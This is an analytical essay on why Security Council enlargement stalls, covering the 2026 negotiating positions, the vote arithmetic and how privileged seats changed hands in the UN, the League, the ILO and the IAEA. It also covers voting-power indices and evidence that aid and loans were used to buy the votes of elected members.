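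The G4 had already rejected fixed regional seats in February, arguing that a member that might lose its seat is an elected member, whatever its title. The African Group ruled out renewable seats as a substitute for permanent ones. Uniting for Consensus would presumably object to the veto, which it wants to abolish. China has been more favorable, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, said in October that more and more states were interested in rotating regional seats and called the idea fairer than expanding the present categories.

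Delegates discussed the veto in April. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript of that meeting, Brazil repeated the G4's 2005 offer that new permanent members would not use their veto until a review after fifteen years. Sierra Leone, speaking for the African Group, rejected any transitional arrangement. It argued that a permanent seat without a veto would be "permanent in name but unequal in practice" and that members had to settle the question as part of the reform. The African Group would rather abolish the veto, but as long as the five permanent members have it, the group wants it for Africa too.

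On 10 June the co-chairs circulated a revised paper listing where delegations agreed and disagreed. IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026) reports that the G4 found it deeply regrettable that the paper still did not record majority support for adding both permanent and non-permanent seats. The paper contained no draft amendment, and on 28 July the Assembly carried the talks over again.

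On 26 October, India's ambassador, P. Harish, complained that some states had turned consensus into a "disguised, de facto veto", although the 2008 decision asks only for the widest possible acceptance (IANS, *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing*, 2026). IANS identifies these states as the Uniting for Consensus group and says they allow no text until there is consensus, though there is no realistic way to reach consensus without one.

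China had made the same demand for consensus four days earlier. In the Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026), Fu Cong warns that introducing a consolidated model, text-based talks or deadlines before there is "a clear consensus" would only deepen the disputes. China, a permanent member, was opposing the next procedural step long before there was anything to ratify.

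India also moved closer to Africa's position in October. Harish dismissed permanent membership without a veto as second-class and insisted that all permanent members should have the veto for as long as it exists. This makes the G4's offer harder to present as a concession, though it does not strictly contradict the offer, which postpones the use of the veto and leaves open whether new members will ever get it.

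No model for reforming the Council had universal support in 2026, according to Alexander Alimov, a Russian deputy foreign minister. Interfax's *В МИД РФ заявили, что первые договоренности по реформе Совбеза ООН ожидаются* (2026) announced in its headline that the ministry expected the first agreements by the end of the year. But Alimov, whom it quoted, expected only a new round of talks to start in about December. A month later his colleague at the UN, Anna Evstigneeva, also said there was no agreed model, in RIA Novosti's *Согласованной модели реформы Совбеза ООН пока нет, заявили в ООН* (2026). According to IANS's *UNGA president 'intends to lead' UNSC reform process* (2026), the new president of the Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, intends to lead the reform process. Razali also led it as president, and Rahman still needs the votes to pass a reform.

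### Why 129 votes are hard to find

An amendment needs 129 of the Assembly's 193 votes before it goes to governments for ratification, so any 65 members can stop it by voting no, abstaining or staying away.

If Africa's 54 members all oppose a plan, 139 possible votes remain. The plan needs 129, so eleven more opponents can block it. Uniting for Consensus has thirteen members, none of them African, so a plan that both groups oppose can get at most 126 votes. The G4 therefore cannot win without African support unless it wins over some of its declared opponents.

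Uniting for Consensus is much weaker if the Assembly votes. Its thirteen members would need 52 more states to block a text, whereas in consensus talks they can block one alone. This is why both the group and India care so much about procedure.

India's complaint, however, leaves out that any member can submit a draft amendment to the Assembly without waiting for the negotiators, as the G4 did in 2005. Resolution 53/30 requires the votes of two thirds of the members, not consensus. In 2011 the G4 circulated a short draft resolution in favour of enlarging both categories, and about eighty states supported it. That was well short of two thirds, and the G4 never called a vote. The majority it claims today may be real, but a bare majority of the Assembly is 97 states, 32 fewer than an amendment needs. Favouring the enlargement of both categories also commits a state to less than voting for a list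 of states with a particular kind of veto.

A simplified example shows how UN members can all want a larger Council and still reject every plan for one. In it, the 193 members form three blocs. One has 54 votes, like Africa, and insists on new permanent seats with a veto. Another has 75 and wants new permanent seats without a veto. The third has 64 and wants to add only elected seats. Each bloc prefers its own plan to the present Council, but prefers the present Council to either of the other plans.

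| Bloc | Permanent seats with a veto | Permanent seats without a veto | Elected seats only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 states | For | Against | Against |
| 75 states | Against | For | Against |
| 64 states | Against | Against | For |
| Votes in favour | 54 | 75 | 64 |

All 193 member states favour enlarging the Council, but the most popular plan has 75 votes, 54 short of the 129 it needs. If those 75 states accepted new vetoes, the plan that includes a veto would pass with exactly 129 votes, and a single defection or absence would defeat it.

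The sizes of the two larger blocs are invented, and real governments are less rigid. The important assumption is that each bloc would rather keep the present Council than accept its second choice. The Charter's history makes this preference sensible. Members have enlarged the Council once in eighty years, so an African government that accepted a seat without a veto might wait another sixty years for a better one. Its case would also be weaker, since other states could say that Africa already had its seat. A promised review would offer little reassurance, because any new right to a veto that came out of it would need another amendment, ratified by all five permanent members, unless the original text had already made the extension automatic. The rule that protects permanent seats also makes a bad compromise hard to correct, so the states that most want change have reason to hold out.

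Permanent seats make the division worse, because each candidate has a rival nearby. Pakistan opposes India, Italy opposes Germany, Mexico and Argentina oppose Brazil, and South Korea opposes Japan. The African and Asian states of 1963 avoided this problem by asking for elected seats. Adding only elected seats would probably still be the easiest enlargement for the permanent members to ratify, but the G4 and the African Group now reject it because they want permanent seats.

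### Do the permanent five block enlargement?

The permanent members have never blocked an enlargement of the Council by refusing to ratify it, though critics often say that they block reform. The only enlargement that ever reached them was the one of 1963, and all five ratified it, including the two that had voted against it in the Assembly. The non-aligned draft of 1979, Razali's plan and the three drafts of 2005 all lapsed without an Assembly vote, and the negotiations since 2009 have not produced a draft amendment.

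Permanent members have still obstructed reform before it reached ratification. China and the United States campaigned against the G4 in 2005, and China now opposes starting work on a text. Each has only one vote in the General Assembly, so they relied on persuasion, pressure on smaller states and the custom of consensus. That custom gives every delegation a hidden veto, since any of them can withhold consent, and China's is formally no stronger than Italy's. Interfax reports that Alimov told *Izvestia* there could be no question of Moscow "blocking" anything while the talks were at such an early stage. That is true of blocking ratification, but Russia also says that it will accept new members only from Africa, Asia and Latin America, and it has long counted Japan as part of the West. On those terms it would reject Germany and Japan, two of the four G4 countries.

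Another possibility is that the expectation of a refusal blocks enlargement. If governments believe the five will never ratify, they have little reason to spend years on a compromise, and the quarrels among the other members would then result from the permanent members' power. There is good evidence that expectations work this way on abolishing the veto. Italy told the April meeting that Uniting for Consensus would like to abolish it, but that this needed the consent of the five and seemed out of reach for now, so the group was concentrating on limiting its use.

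The argument is weaker for enlargement, where the G4 has not stopped trying. It has held the same position for twenty-one years and made its plan easier for the permanent five to accept by postponing the new members' vetoes. That concession is one reason the plan failed to win African support. The other disputes do not seem to depend on the permanent members either. Even if Article 108 did not mention them and required only 129 votes and 129 ratifications, Pakistan would still oppose a permanent seat for India. In 2005, the African Union would still have refused a seat without a veto, and the G4 would still have been short of votes.

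Other states may nevertheless find it easier to hold out if they expect the permanent five to refuse ratification. An African government that doubts whether any plan can survive ratification loses nothing by insisting on a full veto, and it avoids an argument at home about settling for less. Italy and Pakistan can defend a position that prevents agreement without having to answer for the result. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish these calculations from a sincere objection to second-class seats. The available evidence suggests that disagreement among the other members has been enough to stop every plan so far, and that the permanent five have encouraged that disagreement more than they have caused it.

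The permanent five's power to refuse ratification would matter much more if that disagreement ended. The most plausible route to 129 votes is a deal between the G4 and Africa, probably with vetoes for the new members. The United States ruled out new vetoes in 2024, even while offering Africa permanent seats, and Russia objects to Germany and Japan. In 1965 the Soviet Union and France ratified an amendment they had voted against, but it left the five's privileges intact. Under a deal that included new vetoes, the five would have to share the veto with as many as six other states.

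## How privileged seats change hands

No amendment has added or removed a permanent member of the Security Council, but two of the five seats have changed occupants, China's in 1971 and the Soviet Union's in 1991. Both times, governments avoided the Charter amendment process in Article 108 by agreeing that the seat still belonged to the same state.

### China's seat, 1971

The Republic of China signed the Charter in 1945. Four years later the Communists won the civil war and founded the People's Republic in Beijing. The defeated government withdrew to Taiwan and ruled little more than that island, but it kept the UN seat and its veto for another twenty-two years. It used the veto once, in 1955, to keep Mongolia out of the UN.

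Beijing's supporters argued that China had been a member all along and that the only question was which government could send its delegates. The General Assembly decides for itself whose credentials to accept, whereas Taipei could have vetoed Beijing's admission as a new member or its own expulsion, and could have refused to ratify any change to Article 23. Both Chinese governments made the argument easier, since each claimed to govern all of China and neither wanted a separate seat for Taiwan.

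For two decades, the United States held off a decision on which government would represent China. Until 1960 it persuaded the Assembly every year to postpone the matter. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, this became harder as newly independent Asian and African states joined. From 1961 the United States relied on a ruling that any change in China's representation was an "important question" and needed a two-thirds majority. Because of that rule, Taipei kept the seat in 1970 even though 51 states voted for Beijing and 49 against.

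On 25 October 1971 the Assembly rejected the American two-thirds requirement by 59 votes to 55. The China Project's *When the PRC won the ‘China’ seat at the UN* recounts that Taipei's delegation left before the main vote. The Assembly then adopted resolution 2758 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. Those 76 votes were just over two thirds of the 111 cast, so the resolution would have passed even with the two-thirds requirement, unless some governments changed sides only after seeing which side was winning.

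The resolution's full text is in Thant (1971), *Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General*, which informed the Council's president of the result. The Assembly decided "to restore all its rights to the People's Republic of China", recognised its delegates as China's only legitimate representatives, and expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", Taipei's leader. Legally, the Assembly expelled a delegation rather than a member state. The resolution also describes the People's Republic as one of the five permanent members, and the Council accepted this without holding its own vote. The text does not mention Taiwan, and governments still disagree about whether it settled the island's status.

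By then hardly anyone defended Taipei's veto. Even the US proposal would have given Beijing the permanent seat and let Taipei stay in the General Assembly as an ordinary member.

### Russia's letter, 1991

On 21 December 1991 eleven former Soviet republics, meeting in Alma-Ata, declared that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist and agreed to support Russia in continuing the Soviet Union's UN membership, including its permanent seat on the Security Council. Three days later President Boris Yeltsin wrote to the Secretary-General that the Russian Federation was continuing the Soviet membership with the republics' support, and asked the UN to use the new name. The Secretary-General circulated the letter, no member objected, and neither the General Assembly nor the Security Council held a vote. The Soviet ambassador, Yuli Vorontsov, stayed on as Russia's ambassador.

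Russia claimed to be the same state as the Soviet Union, with a new name and smaller borders. A new state would have had to apply for UN membership, which would not have given it a permanent seat. The UN had set a precedent in 1947, when it treated India as the continuing member after partition and required Pakistan to apply. Russia had about three quarters of Soviet territory, half the population, the capital and control of the nuclear arsenal.

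The argument's weak point was that India had never dissolved, whereas the republics had just announced that the Soviet Union no longer existed. A state that has disappeared cannot continue under another name, so on this view the Soviet Union's membership should have lapsed. The republics could have avoided the problem by seceding one by one until only Russia remained, but events moved too fast.

A similar claim failed the following year. Serbia and Montenegro claimed to continue Yugoslavia's membership, but the other former Yugoslav republics objected, and the Council and the Assembly told Belgrade to apply as a new member, which it did in 2000. Serbia and Montenegro had less than half of Yugoslavia's population, which made their claim weaker than Russia's, but the most important difference was probably that Russia's neighbours had agreed to its claim.

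The other former Soviet republics had little to gain from disputing Russia's claim to the Soviet seat. Ukraine and Belarus had held their own UN seats since 1945, and most of the others were about to apply for theirs. Western governments wanted one state to take responsibility for the Soviet nuclear weapons and debts. An empty permanent seat would also have forced members to reopen Article 23, when Japan and Germany were already asking for seats and Britain and France did not want to discuss theirs. Ukraine did contest the succession in December 2022, ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion. Its foreign ministry declared that Russia was occupying the Soviet seat illegally and called for Russia's removal, but no UN body acted on this.

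### Britain and France

Article 23 still lists China and Russia under their old names. The names cause no problems because governments have agreed on who holds those seats, but this kind of agreement can only settle which government represents a listed state, not whether the state should still be on the list.

Britain and France have kept their permanent seats even as their relative power has declined. In 1945 both ruled large empires, and French law treated Algeria as part of France. Both have since lost almost all of that territory. Each now has less than one per cent of the world's population, Japan and Germany each pay a larger share of the UN budget than either of them, and India's economy is bigger than France's. There would be a case for calling a permanent seat vacant only if its holder ceased to exist as a state and had no agreed successor.

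### The League Council

The League of Nations had a more flexible rule. Its Covenant gave permanent Council seats to the five main Allied powers of the First World War, and let the Council create more with the approval of a majority of the Assembly, without any ratification. Gidney, in *The Development Dichotomy*, notes that Germany became a permanent member in 1926 and the Soviet Union in 1934.

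Germany's seat caused the League's worst quarrel over membership. Germany had accepted its western borders in the Locarno treaties of 1925, and its admission to the League with a permanent seat was part of the settlement. When the League met in March 1926 to approve the admission, Poland, Spain and Brazil asked for permanent seats too. Brazil held an elected seat, and because the Council decided by unanimity, Brazil could block Germany's permanent seat until it got one itself. The meeting broke up without admitting Germany.

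A committee then found a compromise. Germany would be the only new permanent member, but the number of elected seats would rise from six to nine, and a few states could stand for immediate re-election. Poland accepted one of these semi-permanent places. Spain announced it was leaving but later changed its mind. Brazil gave notice in June and never came back. Germany took its seat in September.

The G4 face the same difficulty today. The League still managed to admit Germany, a former enemy, within months of the first attempt. It was much worse at keeping its great powers. Japan and Germany gave notice of withdrawal in 1933 and Italy in 1937, and the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939, which left Britain and France as the only permanent members.

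### The ILO's states of chief industrial importance

The 1919 peace conference also founded the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards. Governments, employers and workers all sit on its Governing Body. Britain wanted to reserve government seats there for the same five Allies. Belgium's representative, Emile Vandervelde, replied that winning the war did not qualify a state to run a labour organisation. The conference therefore assigned eight seats by criterion, reserving them for the states "of chief industrial importance", and left a committee of experts to define the phrase.

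Gidney describes how the experts chose seven measures. Four concerned size: the industrial workforce, the horsepower used in industry, the length of railways and the merchant fleet. The other three were workforce and horsepower relative to population, and railway length relative to area. The leading state on each measure scored 100 and the others scored in proportion. Every measure of size except railways counted double. The committee named the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Belgium and Switzerland.

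India, then under British rule but an ILO member in its own right, complained within days. Its delegation discovered that the committee had hardly used its own formula. Malcolm Delevingne, the British member, admitted that the committee had too little data before the first conference, so it picked the states "popularly supposed" to be the most important. It had chosen Switzerland for its long record in labour regulation. When the United States stayed out, the Governing Body gave the vacant seat to Denmark, although several states with no seat ranked higher.

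Later calculations put India ahead of Switzerland by 252 points to 214. About 239 of India's points came from the measures of size, while 176 of Switzerland's came from the three relative measures. The ranking therefore depended mostly on the choice between size and development. Indian delegates mocked the relative measures by imagining a model state in the garden of the League's headquarters. It would have one industrial worker, two inhabitants and barely room for a railway, and the formula would rank it fourth in the world.

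The ILO asked the Italian statistician Corrado Gini for better measures, then dropped them because too few states could supply the figures. On the original data, India came eighth and won a seat if the committee added up the scores, but came eleventh if it added up each state's rank on each measure. India's position depended just as much on the definition of a worker. India claimed 20 million industrial workers, but the committee counted 8 million because it left out most farm workers and artisans.

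In September 1922 the League Council, which heard appeals, gave reserved seats to India and Canada in place of Denmark and Switzerland. Britain had pressed for both, and India had privately threatened to cut its contribution to the League. The French delegate conceded that the man in the street would think India a greater industrial state than Sweden. A few weeks later an ILO commission proposed reducing the reserved seats to six, which would have taken away India's and Canada's new seats. Both countries opposed the proposal, although Canada said it would accept a fully elected body. The conference voted 62 to 8 to keep the eight reserved seats.

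The ILO's Governing Body now has ten reserved seats, held by Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States. The Governing Body decides who gets them after hearing from an expert committee, and a state can appeal to the annual conference of all members. Six of the ten were on the 1919 list, and Brazil still held an ordinary elected seat in 1944, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Renewal of the Composition of the Governing Body*. The ILO changed its selection measures several times in the 1930s and 1940s and replaced them with nominal GDP in 1983, which finally settled India's argument in favour of size.

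The list has not changed since 1983, except that Russia replaced the Soviet Union. It still nearly matches the ten largest economies, though Canada and Brazil are almost level for tenth place. The ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026) records that the Governing Body decided in spring 2026 to make a new determination and put it on the agenda for November.

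Most ILO members would rather abolish the reserved seats. A 1986 amendment would do so and divide the government seats among the regions. It needs ratification by 125 states, including five of the ten that hold reserved seats, according to Irish Legal News' *Ireland backs reform of International Labour Organisation’s governing body*. By 2023 well over a hundred states had ratified it, but only two of the ten, India and Italy, had done so. At least three of the other eight (Brazil, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States) also had to ratify it. The amendment was still not in force when the Governing Body reviewed it in spring 2026.

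### The IAEA's most advanced states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. Each year the outgoing Board designates some members of the next one, and the General Conference, which includes all member states, elects the rest.

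*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the rule to twelve states that met in Washington in 1956 to finish the draft Statute. The Board would designate the five members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of nuclear raw materials, and then the most advanced state in each of eight regions that the five did not cover. Two more seats would rotate among four named producers of raw materials (Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal), and one would go to a supplier of technical assistance.

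Egypt wanted states that claimed to be advanced to prove it. India warned that domination by a few industrial countries could create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before. But it also drew up the first version of the eight regions, one of which was South Asia, where India had no serious rival.

Eleven of the first Board's thirteen designated members came from the twelve states that had drafted the rule. The other two were Japan and Sweden. Belgium, the remaining drafter, was on the list of producers waiting for a turn. The drafters were mostly the states with the reactors and the uranium, so almost any technical test would have favoured many of them, but a test based on technology alone would probably not have needed a separate category to include Portugal.

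The IAEA Statute sets no formula for measuring which states are most advanced in nuclear technology. By 1963 Argentina had replaced Brazil as Latin America's designated member of the Board, and Brazil had moved to an elected seat. In 1977 the Board designated Egypt for Africa in place of South Africa, which had a much larger nuclear industry but was by then diplomatically isolated because of apartheid. When China joined in 1984, members amended the Statute to add a designated seat, so no member lost its place. The Board still designates members every year, and in June 2026 the EU took note of the designations for 2026–27 in the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026).

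A 1999 amendment would enlarge the IAEA's Board from 35 members to 43 and raise the number of designated seats from 13 to 18. Two thirds of the agency's members must accept it. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) counted 68 of the 120 required acceptances in June 2025. Niger and Senegal have accepted since then, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*, so 50 more are needed. At the recent rate of about two a year, reaching 120 would take another 25 years. Britain, France, Canada and Japan accepted long ago, but the United States, Russia, China and India have not.

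Even 120 acceptances would not be enough, because the IAEA's Board and General Conference would each also have to approve, by ninety per cent of those voting, a list that assigns every member to a region. Seventeen members belonged to no regional group in 2023, when Kazakhstan got the General Conference to recognise a list of them (The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advocates for Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States* (2023)).

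### Whether a test keeps the list current

| Body | Basis for a privileged seat | Who decides | States that lost a privileged seat but stayed in the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Name in the Charter | All members, by amendment | None |
| League Council | Name in the Covenant, or later addition | The Council unanimously, with an Assembly majority | None |
| ILO | Chief industrial importance | The Governing Body | Belgium, Canada, Denmark and Switzerland, among others |
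| IAEA | Most advanced in atomic technology, partly by region | The outgoing Board | Brazil (by 1963), South Africa (1977) |

States have lost privileged seats only in the two organisations that use a test. The ILO's list has changed more than the other organisation's, and now includes four states that were not on the first list and omits two that were. A test can therefore keep a list roughly current, which nothing in the UN Charter does.

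Incumbents also wrote both tests and still apply them. A test that uses published figures limits them more than one that relies on judgement. India could show that it outscored Switzerland, and the ILO then had to change either its formula or its list. South Africa had no comparable figure in 1977. But India's score did not win the seat by itself. Its delegation had complained for nearly three years and needed a British ally on the League Council. Poland supplied statistics that put it in eighth place, but the League Council took its case less seriously than India's.

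The ILO and the IAEA could change their lists because much less was at stake. Neither organisation gives its privileged members a veto, and a state that loses a reserved seat can stand for election to an ordinary one. A permanent member of the Security Council that failed a test for keeping its seat would lose the veto that protects it from sanctions. It would have far more reason to fight over how the test was defined, and might leave the UN if it lost.

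The two stalled amendments also complicate the usual explanation for the Security Council's rigidity, which is that any one of the five can refuse to ratify. No single state can block either amendment. In the ILO, blocking takes six of the ten privileged states, and enough of them have declined to ratify to hold up the amendment for forty years. In the IAEA, the privileged states have no special power over amendments, and several of them have accepted the change. Most of the missing acceptances are from ordinary members, many of which probably have no strong objection and no reason to hurry. The agency's 1961 amendment, which added two elected seats, took only sixteen months to enter into force.

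### Survivors

The Security Council is an appealing precedent partly because it has survived. Its predecessor, the League Council, also gave named great powers permanent seats but lasted about twenty years, so survival does not look typical when both are counted. Someone studying privileged seats in 1940 would have concluded that they do not keep an organisation together.

The League had admitted Germany and the Soviet Union, the two most important powers missing from its original Council apart from the United States, so an outdated list does not explain its failure. The ILO, whose list changed repeatedly, outlived the League and is now more than a century old. A flexible list therefore neither prevents an organisation from lasting nor guarantees that it will.

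Four cases cannot establish much more than this, especially as the three survivors are not independent. All three have operated since 1945 without a general war between the great powers, which may have helped them survive more than any rule about seats. Japan, Germany and Italy all left the League even though they had permanent seats and a veto over most of its decisions, which makes it harder to credit the veto with keeping great powers in the UN.

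## What an elected seat is worth

States without a permanent seat on the Security Council also need a reason to accept the arrangement, and the Charter offers them, among other things, a turn in an elected seat. Governments campaign for these seats for years. In 2020 Canada, Ireland and Norway competed for two of them, and Canada lost for the second time in a decade. Yet an elected member has no veto, leaves after two years and very rarely casts a deciding vote.

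### Voting power

The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, measures how much power a voting rule gives each member. In their model, members join in support of a draft resolution one at a time, in random order. The member whose arrival gives the draft enough support to pass is pivotal. A member's score is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal, so the scores add up to 100 per cent.

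On the present Council, a draft passes in this exercise once it has nine supporters, including all five permanent members. An elected member is therefore pivotal only if it joins ninth, after the five permanent members and three other elected members. Its chance of joining ninth is one in fifteen. The eight members ahead of it could be any of 3,003 groups drawn from the other fourteen, and only 84 of those include all five permanent members. Its score is therefore 1/15 × 84/3,003, or about 0.19 per cent. The ten elected members together have about 1.9 per cent, and the five permanent members split the rest equally, with about 19.6 per cent each.

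A permanent member thus has 105 times the voting power of an elected one. Wolfram's *Power Voting Systems Like the United Nations Security Council* points out that the Council's rule is equivalent to giving each permanent member seven votes and each elected member one, with 39 votes needed to pass. The difference in power is much larger than seven to one because a draft without the support of all five permanent members can reach at most 38 votes, however many elected members support it.

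The last two rows of the table apply the same method to the 25-seat Council in the G4's 2005 plan, assuming that a decision needs fourteen votes.

| Council | Votes needed | Each member with a veto | Each member without a veto | All members without a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945: 5 vetoes, 6 other members | 7 of 11 | 19.7% | 0.22% | 1.3% |
| Since 1965: 5 vetoes, 10 others | 9 of 15 | 19.6% | 0.19% | 1.9% |
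| 25 seats: 5 vetoes, 20 others | 14 of 25 | 19.5% | 0.12% | 2.4% |
| 25 seats: 11 vetoes, 14 others | 14 of 25 | 9.1% | 0.0001% | 0.002% |

India's complaint about "second-class" permanent seats makes sense in terms of voting power. On a Council of 25, a permanent seat without a veto would give India about 0.12 per cent of the voting power, less than it had as an elected member in 2021 and 2022. With a veto it would have 9.1 per cent, about 75 times as much. The present five would then fall from 19.5 per cent each to 9.1 per cent, which gives them a strong reason to refuse.

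India's ambassador, P. Harish, also argued in October 2026 that the enlargement of 1965 had strengthened the five by changing the ratio of permanent to elected members from 5:6 to 5:10, according to The New Indian Express' *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be ‘second-class’* (2026). He is right if one permanent seat is compared with one elected seat, since the permanent seat went from being worth 91 times as much to 105 times. But the elected members' combined share rose slightly, though more members now divide it.

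Adding seats hardly changes the distribution of power, but weakening the veto would. Gould and Rablen (2017) assessed eleven reform proposals for fairness and efficiency and found only one that was robustly better than the present rules: requiring two negative votes from permanent members to block a decision. That change alone would raise the ten elected members' combined share of voting power, as measured by the Shapley–Shubik index, from 1.9 per cent to about 16 per cent.

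### What the index leaves out

The calculation assumes that members are equally likely to back a draft in any order, as though they had no allies or convictions. It also assumes that a permanent member either supports a draft or blocks it. In practice permanent members often abstain, and every abstention makes the elected members more important. If two of the five abstain, a resolution needs the votes of six elected members instead of four.

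The index also measures power in a single vote and doesn't account for how long a member serves. If the 188 states without permanent seats took equal turns in the ten elected seats, each would serve two years out of about every 38. A permanent seat without a veto would therefore give India far more influence over time than it has now, even though each of its votes would count for slightly less.

The scores always add up to 100 per cent, so they also don't measure how often the Council can reach a decision. If every member voted yes or no by tossing a coin, a draft would pass about once in 39 attempts on the present Council, and about once in 2,060 on a Council of 25 with eleven vetoes. Real members do not vote at random, but the comparison shows the drawback of India's and Africa's demand for equal treatment. New vetoes would divide power among more states, but they would also make it harder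 for the Council to act.

The largest omission is what happens before the vote, when members write the draft, bargain over its wording and decide whether to put it to a vote. A permanent member may also prefer not to veto, because a veto is public and other governments will ask for its reasons.

### Blocking, drafting and chairing

Any seven elected members can block a resolution by voting no or abstaining, so together they have something like a veto. They have rarely used this power openly. In *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021) counted 2,530 drafts that the Council voted on between 1946 and 2015. It adopted 2,259, permanent members vetoed 230, and only 41 failed for lack of votes. The last figure understates the power, because sponsors who expect to fall short usually withdraw or rewrite the draft.

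One of those failures shows why a permanent member might care about an elected member's abstention. In December 2014 Jordan put forward a draft that set a deadline for ending the Israeli occupation of Palestinian territory. It received eight votes, one too few. The United States voted against it, which would have counted as a veto if one more member had voted in favour. It did not have to use its veto because Nigeria, Rwanda, Lithuania, South Korea and Britain abstained.

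Elected members can also write resolutions. In 2014 Australia, Jordan and Luxembourg drafted resolution 2165, which allowed UN aid convoys to enter Syria without the government's consent. The Council adopted it unanimously, although Russia and China had vetoed several earlier drafts on the Syrian war. Elected members also chair almost all the sanctions committees, which work by consensus, so any member can quietly block a name from being added to a sanctions list. A determined chair can do more. When the Canadian ambassador Robert Fowler chaired the committee on Angola, its investigators published a report in 2000 accusing the presidents of Togo and Burkina Faso of helping the rebels evade sanctions.

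Permanent members nevertheless have large advantages in this work. Their missions have files and experienced staff on every crisis, while half of the elected members are replaced each January. The UN now elects new members in June and lets them observe the Council from October, which gives them three months to learn how it works. Britain, France and the United States also draft most resolutions on particular countries. They often negotiate a text with the other permanent members and show it to the elected members late, when changing a sentence might upset an agreement among the five. An elected member that chairs a sanctions committee may therefore have little say in the resolution that renews those sanctions.

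Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *Of Foxes and Chickens* calls elected members "Passengers on the Council Train" and says that, besides the veto, the permanent members have influence over the agenda, the Secretary-General and senior UN appointments. The description fits much of the Council's routine business, but it is less accurate when the permanent members are too divided to write an acceptable text themselves, as they were over Gaza.

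### The Gaza drafts

On 22 March 2024 Russia and China vetoed an American draft on the war in Gaza. The ten elected members had been preparing their own. It demanded a ceasefire for the rest of Ramadan, leading to a lasting one, and the immediate and unconditional release of all hostages. The elected members had originally written "permanent", but changed it to "lasting" to satisfy the United States. Russia proposed from the floor to restore "permanent", but got only three votes. On 25 March the Council adopted the elected members' text as resolution 2728, with fourteen votes in favour and the United States abstaining.

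The elected members offered a text that came from neither side of the quarrel among the permanent members, and they worded it so that the United States could let it pass. They probably influenced the timing and wording more than the underlying policy, since the American position had already been moving and the failed American draft also mentioned an immediate ceasefire. Their success was also limited because the United States called the resolution non-binding, which several other members disputed, and the fighting continued well beyond Ramadan.

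In November 2024 the elected members tried again with a draft demanding an "immediate, unconditional and permanent ceasefire" and the release of the hostages. The United States vetoed it, objecting that the ceasefire did not depend on the hostages' release. The elected members brought further drafts in June and September 2025, and the United States vetoed both, according to Security Council Report. All three vetoed drafts had fourteen votes in favour, as resolution 2728 had, so the outcome each time depended on whether the United States was willing to abstain.

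The United States drafted Resolution 2803, which eventually set out international arrangements for Gaza. Adopted in November 2025, it endorsed President Trump's peace plan and authorised an international force. All ten elected members voted for it, and Russia and China abstained. Elected members could draft a compromise that the United States would tolerate, but they could not make the United States accept terms it opposed.

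### Aid for elected members

Elected members have so little formal power that paying for their votes seems odd. Kuziemko and Werker (2006) raised this objection in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, citing earlier calculations with the Shapley–Shubik index, and then tested whether aid rises when a developing country joins the Council. They used American aid figures from 1946 to 2001 and UN figures from 1960 to 2001. They compared each country with itself over time to set aside lasting differences between countries, such as size or strategic position.

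American aid was on average 59 per cent higher during a country's term, although this estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level. UN aid was 8 per cent higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The results were much stronger once Kuziemko and Werker used the number of *New York Times* articles mentioning the Council to separate important years from quiet ones. Members received essentially no extra American aid in quiet years and nearly 170 per cent more in the most important years. Kuziemko and Werker put the gain for a typical member at $16 million in American aid, or $45 million in an important year.

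The timing of the extra aid makes it less likely that the cause was greater attention to a poor country's needs or a longer rise in its diplomatic standing. American aid was at its usual level the year before a country's election to the council, rose in the year of the election, peaked in the second year of the term and then fell back. Among the UN agencies, only UNICEF, whose directors had all been American, gave significantly more to members in important years.

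The 170 per cent figure needs some caution because Kuziemko and Werker measured aid in logarithms and counted a year without aid as one dollar, so a country that went from nothing to a modest grant shows an enormous proportional increase. When they left out the years without aid, the effect in important years was about 40 per cent, and members in quiet years received roughly 40 per cent less than usual. The importance of the year still mattered, but the average effect of a seat depends heavily on how one treats countries that had received no aid.

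### Loans from the IMF and the World Bank

Governments can also pay for support through international lenders. The United States and its allies have the largest shares of votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that are short of foreign currency, usually on condition that they change their economic policies. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) covers 197 countries between 1951 and 2004. Elected members were in an IMF programme in 34 per cent of their years on the Council, compared with 28 per cent for other countries. The gap shrank to about four percentage points after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between countries. Members' programmes also came with fewer conditions, but their loans were no larger.

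Dreher and colleagues found the effect only in low- and middle-income countries. During the Cold War it was also concentrated among states outside the two main military alliances, as one would expect if the loans were meant to influence votes. NATO members would mostly have supported the United States anyway, and Warsaw Pact members would not have changed sides. However, they did not find a larger effect in important years, which had been the aid study's best evidence for vote-buying.

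Elected members also received more development projects from the World Bank, though not larger loans. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) found this in *Development aid and international politics*, which covers 157 countries from 1970 to 2004.

They argue that states buy votes that are rarely decisive because extra votes insure against defections and a large majority makes a decision look more legitimate. Punishing a state for its vote can serve the same purpose. In 1990 Yemen voted against authorising force to expel Iraq from Kuwait. By their account, Secretary of State James Baker passed Yemen's ambassador a note calling it the most expensive vote the ambassador had ever cast. The United States then cut all $70 million of its aid to Yemen, which received no IMF programme for six years.

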